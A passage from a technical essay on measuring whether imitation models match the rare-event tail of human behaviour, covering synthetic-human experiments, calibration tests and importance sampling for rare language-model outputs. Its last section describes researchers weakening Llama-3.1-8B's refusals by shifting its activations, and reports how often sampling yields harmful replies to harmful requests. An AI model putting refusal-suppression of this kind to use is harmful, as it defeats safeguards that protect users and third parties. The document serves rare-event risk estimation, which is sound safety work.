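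- After about five passes through the training data, the error on training sentences was close to zero, however rare they were. On fresh sentences, the error remained and was still larger for rare ones.
- Training on 60 fresh batches of 500,000 sentences reduced the error at first, but the improvement leveled off. Perplexity for the medium-sized model was 21.6 after 30 million sentences, compared with 25.4 for the model trained on one million.
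- The model gave roughly the right probability to sentences with a moderate number of edits, and too much to those with more. It also overestimated strings of random tokens, but not the most common genuine sentences.
- Errors on long sentences were larger than the average error per token multiplied by the length, so a constant error at each token does not fully explain them.
- Languages generated at lower temperatures, which have less entropy, led to larger errors.
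- GPT-2 models that had already trained on ordinary text before learning the language made the same kind of errors.

One headline finding is that the imitator underestimates the log-probability of genuine sentences on average. This was inevitable, because the average error over those sentences is −KL(P‖Q), which is negative for every imperfect imitator. The evidence about the tail comes from how the error changes with rarity, the results on damaged sentences, and the limited benefit of more data.

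Even the trend should be interpreted carefully, because scattered errors can look like underestimation. Suppose two rare sentences are equally probable, and the imitator gives one 1.9 times its true probability and the other 0.1 times. Their total probability is right, but the average error is −0.83, which looks like underestimation by a factor of 2.3. Averaging Q/P, instead of its logarithm, over the genuine sentences in a group gives the likelihood ratio for the group as a whole. Scatter can't explain the result for damaged sentences, because scatter lowers the average error and theirs was above zero.

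However, an editing program produced those sentences, so the experiment doesn't show how often the imitator would write them. To measure that, a tester can sample from the imitator and compute each sample's probability under the synthetic human. *EMO* (2023) did this with GPT-2 Large as the synthetic human. Its training method, which minimizes a different distance from the data, produced samples with much higher probability under the synthetic human than the methods it was compared with. *Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) used GPT-2 Medium in the same role. Its method, based on total variation distance, did better than maximum likelihood on both the imitator's own samples and held-out text. Maximum likelihood is therefore at least partly responsible for the excess probability on poor text.

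### How much the choice of synthetic human matters

LeBrun and colleagues warn that their artificial language probably had less structure than a natural one. They also expected it to be easier to learn than real language because the imitators had the same design as the source. The experiment is also limited as a test of spurious actions, because the source gave every string some probability and so no sentence was truly impossible.

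The design of the synthetic human can reverse a result. *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (2021) tested how well models recover the most probable sequences of a known distribution. One trend flipped when the model had the same form as the distribution it was learning. A tester should therefore use several kinds of synthetic human and give more weight to errors that appear with all of them.

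Later work offers alternatives. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) generates text from a formula in which each token depends on the previous 16. A small GPT model can represent the formula exactly, so any remaining error can't be due to the model's size. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) uses a simpler source, in which each word depends on the previous two, and measures how much probability the model gives to words that are possible in each context and how much is left for spurious ones. As its title suggests, it treats contexts with many possible continuations as the difficult ones, while LeBrun and colleagues found low-entropy languages harder. The results need not conflict, since the first compares contexts within a language and the second compares whole languages.

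Synthetic humans also require a way to combine errors on actions of very different rarity. Squared error is a poor choice because it ignores ratios. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss with an adjustable parameter, α, that sets the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. In its simplest form, the loss for one action is

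P^(α−2) · ∫ (t − P) / t^α dt, with t running from P to Q

At α = 2, the loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. At α = 1 these values are swapped, so that setting is suited to finding spurious actions. The full version adds a small constant to t in the denominator to keep the loss finite when Q is zero. The loss still has no finite value when P is zero and α is below 2, so a tester should report the total Q-probability of impossible actions separately.

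### Newer models and real people

With real people, a tester can compare the imitator's held-out loss with the imitator's entropy, which is its average loss on its own samples. This comparison can reveal an error even though H(P) is unknown. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) introduced it, and Kang and colleagues made it using perplexity.

Comparing the imitator's entropy with its loss can be much more sensitive to contamination than the loss alone. Suppose human entropy is 2.3 nats and an otherwise perfect imitator spreads a total probability of 0.001 evenly over 50,000 tokens that people never write. Its entropy then exceeds its loss by about 0.015 nats, 15 times the rise in the loss. If the gap has a standard deviation of 2 nats per action, about 100,000 human actions would be enough to detect it. But other errors also affect the gap, and putting slightly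 too much probability on common actions could bring it back to zero.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) applied the comparison to base models with up to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia passages, stories and computer programs. Their entropy was much higher than their loss on human text, and the gap grew as the continuations got longer. Larger models were hardly better on Wikipedia and stories, but moderately better on code.

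A simple theory predicts this difference. Suppose a model goes off course whenever it writes a token that appeared only once in its training data. If token frequencies follow a power law with exponent α (unrelated to the loss above), then with m training tokens, the probability of writing one of these tokens is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). For code, α is about 1.5, so a thousand times as much data reduces the probability to a tenth. For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the probability barely falls.

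These results fit LeBrun and colleagues' conclusion that models spread probability too evenly, and they come from much larger models trained on human text. The results don't show whether the extra probability goes to nonsense or to ordinary but unlikely words. As in the comparison on Reddit comments, instruction tuning reversed the error, leaving the largest models with too little entropy.

*Cloze* tests, in which participants supply the next word of an unfinished sentence, allow a more direct comparison with people. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared Pythia models with human answers to 3,085 sentences, each with at least 100 responses. The best model assigned a probability of only about 0.25 to words that about 75% of people gave. Larger models ranked the human answers better, but models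 of every size gave them too little probability overall.

The shortfall was largest for moderately common answers, while the probabilities for answers given by about 1% of people were roughly right on average. This differs from the pattern in the artificial language, although 100 responses per sentence are too few to measure anything much rarer than 1%. Participants may also finish sentences differently from the people whose online writing the models learned from. Earlier, *Large-scale cloze evaluation* (2024) found that a small Pythia model ranked people's rare answers too high and their common answers too low.

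Base models of human text therefore probably put some excess probability on things people don't write. Neither this evidence nor the artificial language can give a reliable estimate of how much. A developer can get a better estimate by training a copy of the imitator on a synthetic human, with the same methods and amount of data as for real people, and measuring the copy's errors.

### Splitting the score by probability

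A tester can stop common actions from dominating the average by reporting results separately for each probability band. *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (2026) did this for models that generate graphs. On one dataset, the model's ranking of patterns by frequency had a correlation with the real ranking of 0.91 for common patterns and 0.42 for rare ones. A single overall correlation would have hidden most of that difference.

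Splitting the held-out loss into bands still leaves out actions that nobody took. The tester should also compare the share of human actions in each band with the total probability the imitator gives that band. With real people, the tester has to define the bands by Q because P is unknown. Each of the 50,000 spurious tokens in the example has a Q of two in 100 million, so a band for everything below one in 10 million would contain them all. If none of 3,000 human actions falls in that band, the tester can conclude that the imitator overestimates the band's total probability.

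This works well when each spurious action is much rarer than the real ones. If the imitator instead assigns the whole 0.001 to blank messages, those messages fall in the same band as many real actions, and the excess is a small part of the band's total.

### Reversing the divergence

The opposite divergence, KL(Q‖P), is sensitive to spurious actions, but computing it requires the human probability P of each action sampled from the imitator. Researchers usually substitute the probability from another language model. The resulting score, *generative perplexity*, is low when that model assigns high probability to the imitator's samples.

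Franca and Tong show how badly generative perplexity can fail. They wrote a program that cycles through the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web text in a fixed order. Its generative perplexity under GPT-2 Large was 19.6, better than the 20.7 of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters and not far from the 17.1 of real text. On another dataset, a cycle of 64 tokens scored 29.4, while real text scored 56.9.

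One problem with generative perplexity is that it rewards an imitator for having little variety. *Generative Frontiers* (2026) explains that subtracting the imitator's entropy from the logarithm of the score gives the imitator's KL divergence from the scoring model. That corrects for lost variety, but the scoring model is only an estimate of P. If it assigns too much probability to nonsense, as the models in the artificial-language experiments did, the divergence will understate how unlikely a human is to produce the imitator's nonsense.

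As an alternative, Franca and Tong fit one compression program to human text and another to the imitator's text, then measure how many extra bits each needs to encode held-out text from the other source. The two results approximate the two directions of KL divergence. They rejected their nonsense generators with this measure, but a compression program fitted to a limited human sample contains no information about which of the actions missing from that sample are possible.

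### Scoring deliberately implausible actions

A tester can also write down actions that no person should take and look up their probabilities under Q. For language, the comparison has to control for everything else that makes a sentence improbable, because a correct sentence full of rare words can be less probable than a short ungrammatical one. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) tested 280,000 pairs of English and Chinese sentences and found that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly unless the compared sentences match in meaning.

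*FreqBLiMP* (2026) uses matched pairs of sentences whose words range from common to rare. Correct sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer, as they should, since people also use those words less. White and Arase's earlier paper, *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, used the same kind of pairs and reported that large models still distinguished good sentences from bad ones when the words were rare. This is encouraging evidence about newer models, but it concerns rankings, and tail fidelity depends on ratios.

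An imitator can rate genuine messages as more likely than garbled ones in every pair and still write mostly nonsense. Suppose it gives a genuine message a probability of one in a million and each of 10,000 garbled versions a probability of one in a billion. The genuine message is 1,000 times as likely as any single garbled version, but the garbled versions together are ten times as likely as the genuine message. A tester who scores implausible actions should therefore estimate the total probability of each kind of error as well as the probability of individual examples.

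## Testing when each human context occurs only once

An imitator acts in one context at a time, so a tester would ideally compare Q with P within each context. This is rarely possible with human records, because a detailed context almost never occurs twice. Two customers may open a chat with the same words, but after a few messages each conversation is probably unique, and no two drivers meet exactly the same arrangement of cars. The tester then has only one human action for each context, which can't show how often people act that way there.

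Repeats are scarce even for very short contexts. *Forking* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recorded which tokens followed each short sequence in about 50 million tokens of training text. In new text, 31% of tokens had never appeared in that record after the same two preceding tokens, and 66% had never appeared after the same three.

### Good-Turing with one action per context

When a context occurs only once, the Good-Turing estimate of its missing mass is useless. The one observed action is necessarily a singleton, so the estimate is always 1/1, or 100%, whatever people usually do in that context. A Good-Turing estimate from n observations is exactly right on average only for the missing mass after n − 1 observations, so estimating the missing mass after one observation requires two.

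Yu and colleagues therefore pool contexts. To estimate how often a new action turns up in contexts observed F times, they use the contexts observed F + 1 times:

N₁(F + 1) / ((F + 1) · n(F + 1))

Here n(F + 1) is the number of such contexts and N₁(F + 1) is the number of singletons within them. For F = 1, the formula gives the share of twice-observed contexts in which the two actions differed. For two-token contexts, this estimate was 0.70, while the measured rate in new text was 0.79. Across contexts observed up to 1,000 times, the estimates were 86% to 94% of the measured rates. Splitting the original text in two produced a similar shortfall, so a difference between the old and new text can't fully explain it.

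The pooled estimate averages over contexts, but it still needs some of them to repeat. If none do, n(2) is zero and the formula gives 0/0.

### Counting rare actions across contexts

Weather forecasters have the same difficulty, since each day's weather happens once. A forecast of a 0.1% chance of extreme rain is hard to judge on any single day, but a forecaster who issues many such forecasts should see extreme rain after about 0.1% of them. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, develop tests based on this idea. For an imitator, the procedure is:

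1. In each human context, mark every action to which Q gives a probability below a threshold fixed in advance.
2. Add up the probability that Q gives to the marked actions.
3. Sum these totals over all contexts. If Q equals P, this is the expected number of marked actions in the human record.
4. Count the marked actions that people actually took, and compare.

Suppose there are 100,000 contexts, and Q gives the marked actions a total probability of 0.001 in each. The expected number of marked actions is then 100, with a standard deviation of about 10 if the observations are independent. A count of 60 would be four standard deviations below the expected number. The likelihood ratio Q/P for the marked actions as a group would then be about 1.7, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 2.2.

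When the actions are whole replies, the tester can't list them all, but can sample replies from the imitator and record the share whose probability falls below the threshold. The sampling errors largely average out over the 100,000 contexts, so drawing 100 replies in each would measure the expected total to within about one.

This test checks the tail directly, unlike held-out log-likelihood. Log-likelihood is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probabilities. Allen and colleagues extend an earlier proof that no proper scoring rule can distinguish the true distribution from one with the wrong tail behavior.

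### Errors that cancel

The total can also agree when Q is wrong in every context. Suppose half the customers in the record are contacting the shop for the first time and half have complained before. The imitator treats them alike, but people don't:

| Contexts | Human rate of marked actions | Rate under Q | Expected if Q is right | Expected from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 repeat complaints | 0.0019 | 0.001 | 50 | 95 |
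| 50,000 first contacts | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 50 | 5 |
| All 100,000 | 0.0010 | 0.001 | 100 | 100 |

The pooled test detects no mismatch, although Q is about half of P for one group and ten times P for the other. Testing each group separately detects both errors, each at more than six standard deviations.

The imitator from the earlier example, which brakes hard at random in one of every 10,000 contexts whether or not a child is in the road, passes the pooled test in the same way. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster whose tail probabilities are 1.5 times the true value half the time and half the true value otherwise, and its forecasts pass at every threshold.

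They also recommend checking how extreme the rare outcomes are, which catches some errors that the count misses. In one of their examples, each forecast is in effect the right one for an unrelated day. The number of extreme days matches the forecasts exactly, but those days are far more extreme than their own forecasts implied.

The main remedy is to sort contexts into bins, using information other than the human action, and repeat the test in each bin. The tester has to think of the right bins, and each added bin leaves fewer rare actions in the others. With 100 expected occurrences and a Bonferroni correction, the tester can use at most about 17 equal bins. With more, even a count of zero in a bin would be too little evidence that Q is too high there.

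Errors can also cancel among the marked actions, as in any class of actions, so the tester should count different kinds separately.

### Ranking the human action

A threshold checks only one part of the distribution. For actions with a natural order, such as braking force, a tester can check the whole distribution with the *probability integral transform* (PIT), which is the probability Q assigns to values no higher than the one the person chose. If Q equals P in every context, the PIT values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 100 out of 100,000 should exceed 0.999.

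The PIT needs a small adjustment for discrete actions. If Q gives a total probability of 0.3 to all lower values and 0.2 to the chosen one, the tester draws the PIT at random between 0.3 and 0.5. Replies have no natural order, but the tester can order them by their probability under Q, which puts the rarest at one end.

If Q is available only through samples, the share of samples at or below the human value approximates the PIT. *Diagnostics for Conditional Density Models and Bayesian Inference Algorithms* (Zhao, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2021) describes this version. The resolution of the approximation depends on the number of samples, so examining the top 0.1% takes at least about 1,000 samples per context.

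Zhao and colleagues also prove that a wrong model can pass at any sample size. The PIT values are uniform whenever the model gives the correct distribution for the features it uses, even if it ignores others that matter. For example, an imitator that ignored the road but reproduced the overall distribution of braking force would pass.

Ranks can also support a test with a stronger guarantee. *GRASP* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) tests models of yes-or-no actions by ranking each real action among several that the model generates for the same context. The null hypothesis is that the average distance between P and Q is at most some tolerance. The false-alarm rate stays below its limit at any sample size, with no assumptions about P or the contexts. The distance can be the average of |P − Q| over contexts, in which opposite errors don't cancel, but the test may still fail to detect such errors.

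### Pairing human and imitator actions

A tester can also draw one imitator action in each human context and compare it with the human's action. If Q equals P everywhere, swapping the two actions in any pair doesn't change the distribution of the data. The tester can therefore compute a p-value for any measure of difference by randomly shuffling the "human" and "imitator" labels within pairs.

In the example with 60 marked human actions, about 100 of the imitator's 100,000 actions would be marked. The person and the imitator would almost never both take a marked action in the same context, so there would be about 160 contexts in which only one did. If Q matched human behavior, people would account for about 80 of these, and 60 is 3.2 standard deviations below that. Adding up Q's probabilities gave a larger gap of four standard deviations, because it avoids the chance variation in the imitator's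 own actions. Pairing is more useful when a rule such as "contains no readable words" defines the marked actions and the tester can only sample from Q.

Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, use a discriminator to look for differences that the tester hasn't thought of. Their method suits an imitator that chooses among a fixed set of options:

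1. Draw one imitator action in each human context.
2. Divide the contexts into groups, such as five.
3. For each group, train a discriminator on the others, giving it both the context and the action.
4. Within the group, compare the score of every human action with that of every imitator action, and record how often the imitator's is higher.
5. Average the results to get T, and reject the imitator if T exceeds 0.5 + δ by more than 1.645 standard errors.

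The tolerance δ is the largest acceptable *separation*, which is the AUC of the best possible discriminator minus 0.5. Separation is between a quarter and a half of the total variation distance. Chen and Lei prove that, for large samples, the test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds even for a poor discriminator, as long as it is stable, meaning that replacing one training example barely changes its scores. In a simpler version, which trains the discriminator on half of the data and tests on the other half, the discriminator doesn't need to be stable.

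The tester can report a 95% lower confidence limit on the separation instead of choosing δ. This limit is T − 0.5 minus 1.645 standard errors. There is no matching upper limit, because a poor discriminator can miss a real difference.

In simulations with 1,000 to 3,000 contexts and no real difference, the method rejected 3.6% to 5.2% of the time. Chen and Lei then tested two classifiers of handwritten digits. Both were 95% accurate, but the lower limit on separation was 0.12 for one and 0.014 for the other. The first was therefore at a total variation distance of at least 0.24 from the real labels, which could not be seen from its accuracy alone.

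The method is poor at detecting errors in the probabilities of rare actions, for the same reason that a discriminator's accuracy is. If an imitator takes spurious actions with probability 0.001 and is otherwise correct, the separation is 0.0005. Detecting it with 80% probability would take about four million human contexts.

### What no test can do without assumptions

Pairing requires the imitator to act in the same contexts as people. If the imitator holds its own conversations instead, there are two sets of contexts, and comparing behavior within contexts becomes much harder. Suppose contexts vary continuously, and a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every possible pair of sources that behave identically in each context. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* that the test then has at most a 5% chance of detecting any difference,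 however large the samples.

When no context occurs twice, some tiny detail of the contexts could explain any difference in the actions. Suppose the records show people threatening to sue more often than the imitator does. The two could still act identically in every context if threats depended on the exact microsecond the last message arrived and the two records covered different microseconds. This is an absurd explanation of how customers behave, but the data can't rule it out.

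The proof builds on Shah and Peters (2018). Their paper, *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, showed the same for testing whether two variables are independent given a third. The undetectable differences need not be small, since some distributions that have them are at a total variation distance of at least 1/24 from every distribution without a difference. But Shah and Peters note that testing becomes possible if the distribution of one variable given the third is known. Pairing meets this condition because exactly half of the actions within each context come from the imitator.

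If the two sets of contexts differ, Lee and colleagues suggest reweighting one to resemble the other. This works only if the tester can accurately estimate how much more common each context is in one set than in the other.

Even with pairing, a tester can't measure P precisely in an individual context. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome in a new context. If contexts never repeat, any interval that is valid for every possible P has a minimum average width that doesn't depend on the sample size. For an action with a probability of 0.001 in every context, Barber's formula gives a minimum average width of 0.01 for a 95% interval, which is ten times the probability itself.

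A simple argument gives an interval not much wider than this minimum. If the average rate is 0.001, at most 5% of contexts can have a rate above 0.02, because a larger share would by itself push the average above 0.001. So the range from 0 to 0.02 contains the true rate in at least 95% of contexts. If Q is 0.001, the likelihood ratio in a given context could be anything from 0.05 upward.

Text is discrete, so two contexts can in principle be identical, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that conditional testing is possible when contexts are discrete. But *Distribution-free inference for regression* (Lee and Barber, 2021) proves that discrete contexts behave like continuous ones if there are too many of them. Interval widths can shrink toward zero only if the number of contexts that hold most of the probability is well below the square of the sample size. For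 100,000 observations, that square is ten billion, and the number of common 20-token conversations is far larger.

### Assuming that similar contexts have similar probabilities

These results no longer apply if P changes gradually from one context to the next, because similar contexts can then stand in for repeats. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) reviews tests that use this assumption. A tester sorts the contexts into narrow bins and shuffles the labels "human" and "imitator" within each bin. The false-alarm rate is reliable only if behavior varies little within a bin.

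Zhao and colleagues use regression instead. They record whether each PIT value falls below some level, such as 0.001, and train a model to predict this from the context. If Q is right, the true probability is 0.001 in every context. To see how far predictions stray from 0.001 by chance, they replace the PIT values with random numbers and retrain many times. The method can show in which kinds of context Q fails, but it needs plenty of data from those contexts, because even 1,000 similar contexts should contain only about one PIT value below 0.001.

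*Trustworthy Predictive Distributions for Tail Events with Semiparametric Diagnostic Transport Maps* (2026) reduces the data needed by assuming that the PIT values in each context follow a particular family of distributions. Common outcomes then help to determine the tail, but the result depends on whether the assumed family is correct in the tail.

Smoothness helps much less when contexts have many features. If the probability changes at most in proportion to the distance between contexts, the best possible error shrinks as n^(−1/(2+d)), where n is the number of observations and d is the number of features. Ignoring constants, 100,000 observations give an error of about 0.02 for one feature and 0.38 for ten. The smoothness assumption is also least convincing for the behavior that matters most here, because a small change in the scene, such as a child stepping into the road, can change almost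 everything about how people brake.

### Creating repeated contexts

A tester can avoid the assumption by showing the same context to several people. Even two people per context can reveal errors that would otherwise cancel. Let y₁ and y₂ be 1 if the first and second person take a marked action and 0 if they don't, and let P and Q stand for the total probabilities of the marked actions in that context. In a context with two responses, the error estimate used by Lee and Barber reduces to

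(y₁ − Q) · (y₂ − Q)

If the two people respond independently, this is (P − Q)² on average. A square is never negative, so overestimates in some contexts can't offset underestimates in others.

Suppose a tester shows each of 100,000 traffic scenes to two drivers. Ten scenes have a child in the road, and both drivers brake hard in only those ten. The imitator brakes hard at the same overall rate, once in 10,000 scenes, but at random. If the drivers also braked at random, the expected number of scenes in which both brake would be 0.001, so the ten observed scenes make the imitator's error obvious.

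Two responses per context are much less informative when moderate errors are spread over many contexts. In the example with first contacts and repeat complaints, both customers would take a marked action in about 18 of every 10 million contexts, compared with 10 if Q were right. Detecting that difference would take more than 10 million contexts.

The alternative is to ask many people about fewer contexts, as in the cloze data that Jacobs and Grobol used. With a budget of 100,000 responses, a tester could put each of 33 questions to about 3,000 people. If nobody chose a particular answer to a question, the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that its rate for that question is below about 0.001. This measures rates directly within each context, but it covers only 33 contexts, and people may respond to a described situation differently from how they would act in it.

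In some activities, the same context recurs naturally. Every standard chess game starts from the same position, so a database of a million games contains a million human choices of White's first move. A tester can compute Q for each of the 20 legal moves. A move that players choose once in 100,000 games would appear about ten times. The tester would have to compare players of similar strength, since beginners and masters have different habits. Many players know openings by heart, so an imitator could match their first moves and still fail in unfamiliar positions later.

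Shortening the context also creates repeats, and Yu and colleagues used this to study how training affects predictions of actions missing from the record. They gave small language models an extra memory for two- and three-token sequences and trained them repeatedly on the same text. From the first pass to the fourth, the average probability on continuations already recorded for a three-token context rose from 0.43 to 0.69. The models' predictions of unrecorded continuations became less accurate, and the gap between training and validation loss was largest for rare contexts. A model without the extra memory got better at predicting unrecorded continuations. Developers who train an imitator with such a memory for several passes over a small human record should check whether it has become too confident in the one action recorded for each context.

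## Measuring the imitator's own tail by importance sampling

Scarce human data limits only the human side of the comparison between Q and P. A tester can run the imitator at will and alter it so that it takes rare actions more often. The tester can therefore use *importance sampling*, which estimates a rare event's probability by drawing from a distribution that makes the event common, called the *proposal*, and reweighting each draw to correct for the change.

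The method doesn't work on people. A shop could provoke its customers until many of them threatened to sue, but it would have to know how much more likely the provocation had made each threat in order to reweight them. That depends on P, which the tester is trying to find.

### The estimator and its precision

Let A be a set of actions, such as all messages without a readable word, and let R be the proposal. The imitator's probability of A is

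Q(A) = Σ Q(a) = Σ R(a) · ( Q(a) / R(a) ), over every action a in A

The second sum is an average over draws from R, in which a draw counts as Q(a)/R(a) if it falls in A and as zero otherwise. The tester therefore draws n actions from R and calculates

estimate = (1/n) · Σ Q(a) / R(a), over the draws that fall in A

The ratio Q(a)/R(a) is the draw's *weight*. The estimate is right on average if R gives nonzero probability to every action in A that the imitator can take.

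For a language model, the tester can compute each weight exactly from next-token probabilities, with the deployed temperature and truncation included in Q. If the tester decides whether a reply is in A from its decoded text, the estimate covers every tokenization of that text.

If we estimate Q(A) by naive sampling from the imitator, the relative standard error after n draws is about 1/√(n · Q(A)). Reducing that error to 10% takes 100 million draws if Q(A) is one in a million, and 100 billion if it is one in a billion.

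With importance sampling, the error depends on the proposal. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error into two parts:

(1/n) · ( (1 − r)/r + χ²/r )

Here r is the proposal's probability of A, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the imitator's behavior within A and the proposal's. The first part is large when the proposal seldom produces A, and the second is large when it produces the actions within A in the wrong proportions. If half the draws fall in A, in the same proportions as under Q, the first part is 1/n and the second is zero. Getting the error down to 10% then takes 100 draws instead of 100 million. If χ² is 3, with r still at one half, it takes 700 draws.

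### How a poor proposal hides part of an event

Suppose the imitator sends an unreadable message with probability one in a million, and 40% of these messages are blank while 60% are strings of punctuation. The tester knows only about the blank ones, so the tester's proposal sends a blank message half the time and otherwise samples from the imitator. In 1,000 draws, about 500 are blank, each with a weight of 0.8 in a million. The estimate is 0.4 in a million with an apparent standard error of 3%, but the true probability is 2.5 times as high.

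A string of punctuation appears in only about one of every 3,300 such runs. When one does appear, its weight of 2 makes that run's estimate about 2,000 times too high. The estimates are therefore right on average across runs, but almost every run gives an underestimate that looks precise.

The usual diagnostic, effective sample size, does not detect this error. For importance weights w, it equals (Σw)²/Σw², which falls when a few large weights dominate. In a typical run of the example, all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is at its maximum. Yang and colleagues warn that a batch of draws can look stable in this way while the proposal undersamples whole parts of the event.

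Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) measured an underestimate of this kind in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They estimated how often a small story-writing model would produce text that a classifier scored as toxic. Two methods with learned proposals came within 8% of the reference value. The researchers then widened the event by lowering the toxicity threshold, which made it 6.6 times as likely, and reused the same samples. The two estimates were then 58% and 61% too low. The reference value for the wider event came from about 300 occurrences in a million naive samples, so chance could not explain the gap. Proposals rebuilt for the wider event might have done better, but a tester who had overlooked part of an event wouldn't know to rebuild them.

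A tester can guard against this by building several proposals in different ways and comparing their estimates. The tester can also try the method on a more common version of the event, where naive sampling can check the estimate. When training a proposal, defining the target too broadly is safer than defining it too narrowly. Draws outside the event get zero weight and waste only computer time, but if the proposal neglects part of the event, that part can be missing from the estimate.

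### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. The tester chooses a score s that rises as the event gets closer, and a series of thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on up to the event itself. The probability of the event is then a product:

Q(s ≥ L₁) · Q(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) · Q(s ≥ L₃, given s ≥ L₂) · …

At each level, the method discards samples that score below the threshold, copies the survivors and varies the copies at random. If 10% of samples survive each of six levels, the estimated probability is one in a million. Estimating it to within 10% takes about 5,400 samples per level, or 32,400 in all, in the ideal case where the samples at each level are independent. The method works only if the score reflects partial progress toward the event, and a yes-or-no event may have no such score.

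Liu and colleagues adapted a related method from physics to text. Their program generates many replies in parallel, each with a weight, and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished replies into groups. It copies replies in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones, then adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. Since the original model generates every token, the estimate is right on average however the program groups the replies.

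The choice of groups still affects precision. In one test, the event had a probability of about 1.2 in 100,000, and each run used 14,336 samples. Random groups gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. The best version grouped early text by the model's internal activations and later text by toxicity score, and it was about twice as efficient as naive sampling. Estimates from the two methods with learned proposals varied more from run to run than naive sampling estimates would have. Rare-event methods do not always save samples, so a tester should check whether they do.

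### Wu and Hilton's comparison

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, made the first systematic comparison of such methods on language models. They estimated how often a random input from a known distribution makes a particular token the model's top choice. Only the input is random, because the model always outputs its top choice. This frequency differs from the rate at which an imitator takes an action, because the imitator samples its actions. If it gave an action a probability of 1% in every context, it would take that action about once in 100 times, even if the action were never its top choice.

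Wu and Hilton tested models with one, two or four layers on eight input distributions. Each distribution drew its tokens independently, for example from the tokens common in Python code or Spanish text. For each combination of model and distribution, they ran 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, and usually chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for naive sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

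Two of the methods used importance sampling:

- *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) makes input tokens more likely if they tend to raise the target's score, and treats each position separately.
- *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) takes a random walk through complete inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work together.

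The other two used *activation extrapolation*, which fits a distribution to the model's internal activations or output scores on ordinary inputs and calculates the event's probability from that distribution:

- *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and pairs every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real activations then give 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target.
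- *Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD) fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the top score.

The table gives each method's average loss. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is p/q − log(p/q) − 1, which penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. "Constant" uses the same best guess for every token, which is roughly as well as naive sampling could do with this budget.

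| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size, and MHIS overtook ITGIS on the larger models. Wu and Hilton attribute MHIS's advantage there to interactions between tokens, which ITGIS ignores. But even the best four-layer result, a loss of 1.48, is poor by the standards of tail fidelity. A method would get the same loss by underestimating every probability by a factor of 3.8 or overestimating every one by a factor of 11.

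These losses also make the methods look somewhat more accurate than they would be in practice. Many raw estimates were zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A tester estimating the probability of a new event has no true probabilities to fit the formula to.

QLD improved with more samples but stopped improving before it matched the importance-sampling methods, which suggests that its two parts are not independent. Wu and Hilton still see promise in activation extrapolation because it doesn't have to find an example of the event. They imagine a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a given hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

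Parulekar and Liu reran the benchmark without the adjustment. Importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, while QLD's estimates were too high, especially for those tokens. Their own method, multilevel splitting on the model's activations, usually did best under losses that treat overestimates and underestimates alike. QLD did better when the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily. They note that the "true" value for a token with a probability of one in a billion comes from only about four occurrences, so its standard error is about 48%.

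### Estimating the probability of whole replies

For an imitator that samples its replies, it is more useful to know the probability of an event over all its possible replies to a fixed context. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimated this probability for harmful replies to 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its top-choice reply, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful reply. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one.

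To build a proposal distribution, Angell and colleagues found a direction in the model's activations that made it less likely to refuse, then shifted the activations in that direction during generation. They also mixed the altered model's token probabilities with the original's and switched back to the original partway through a reply, which kept the importance weights from varying too much. The resulting estimates matched those from naive sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

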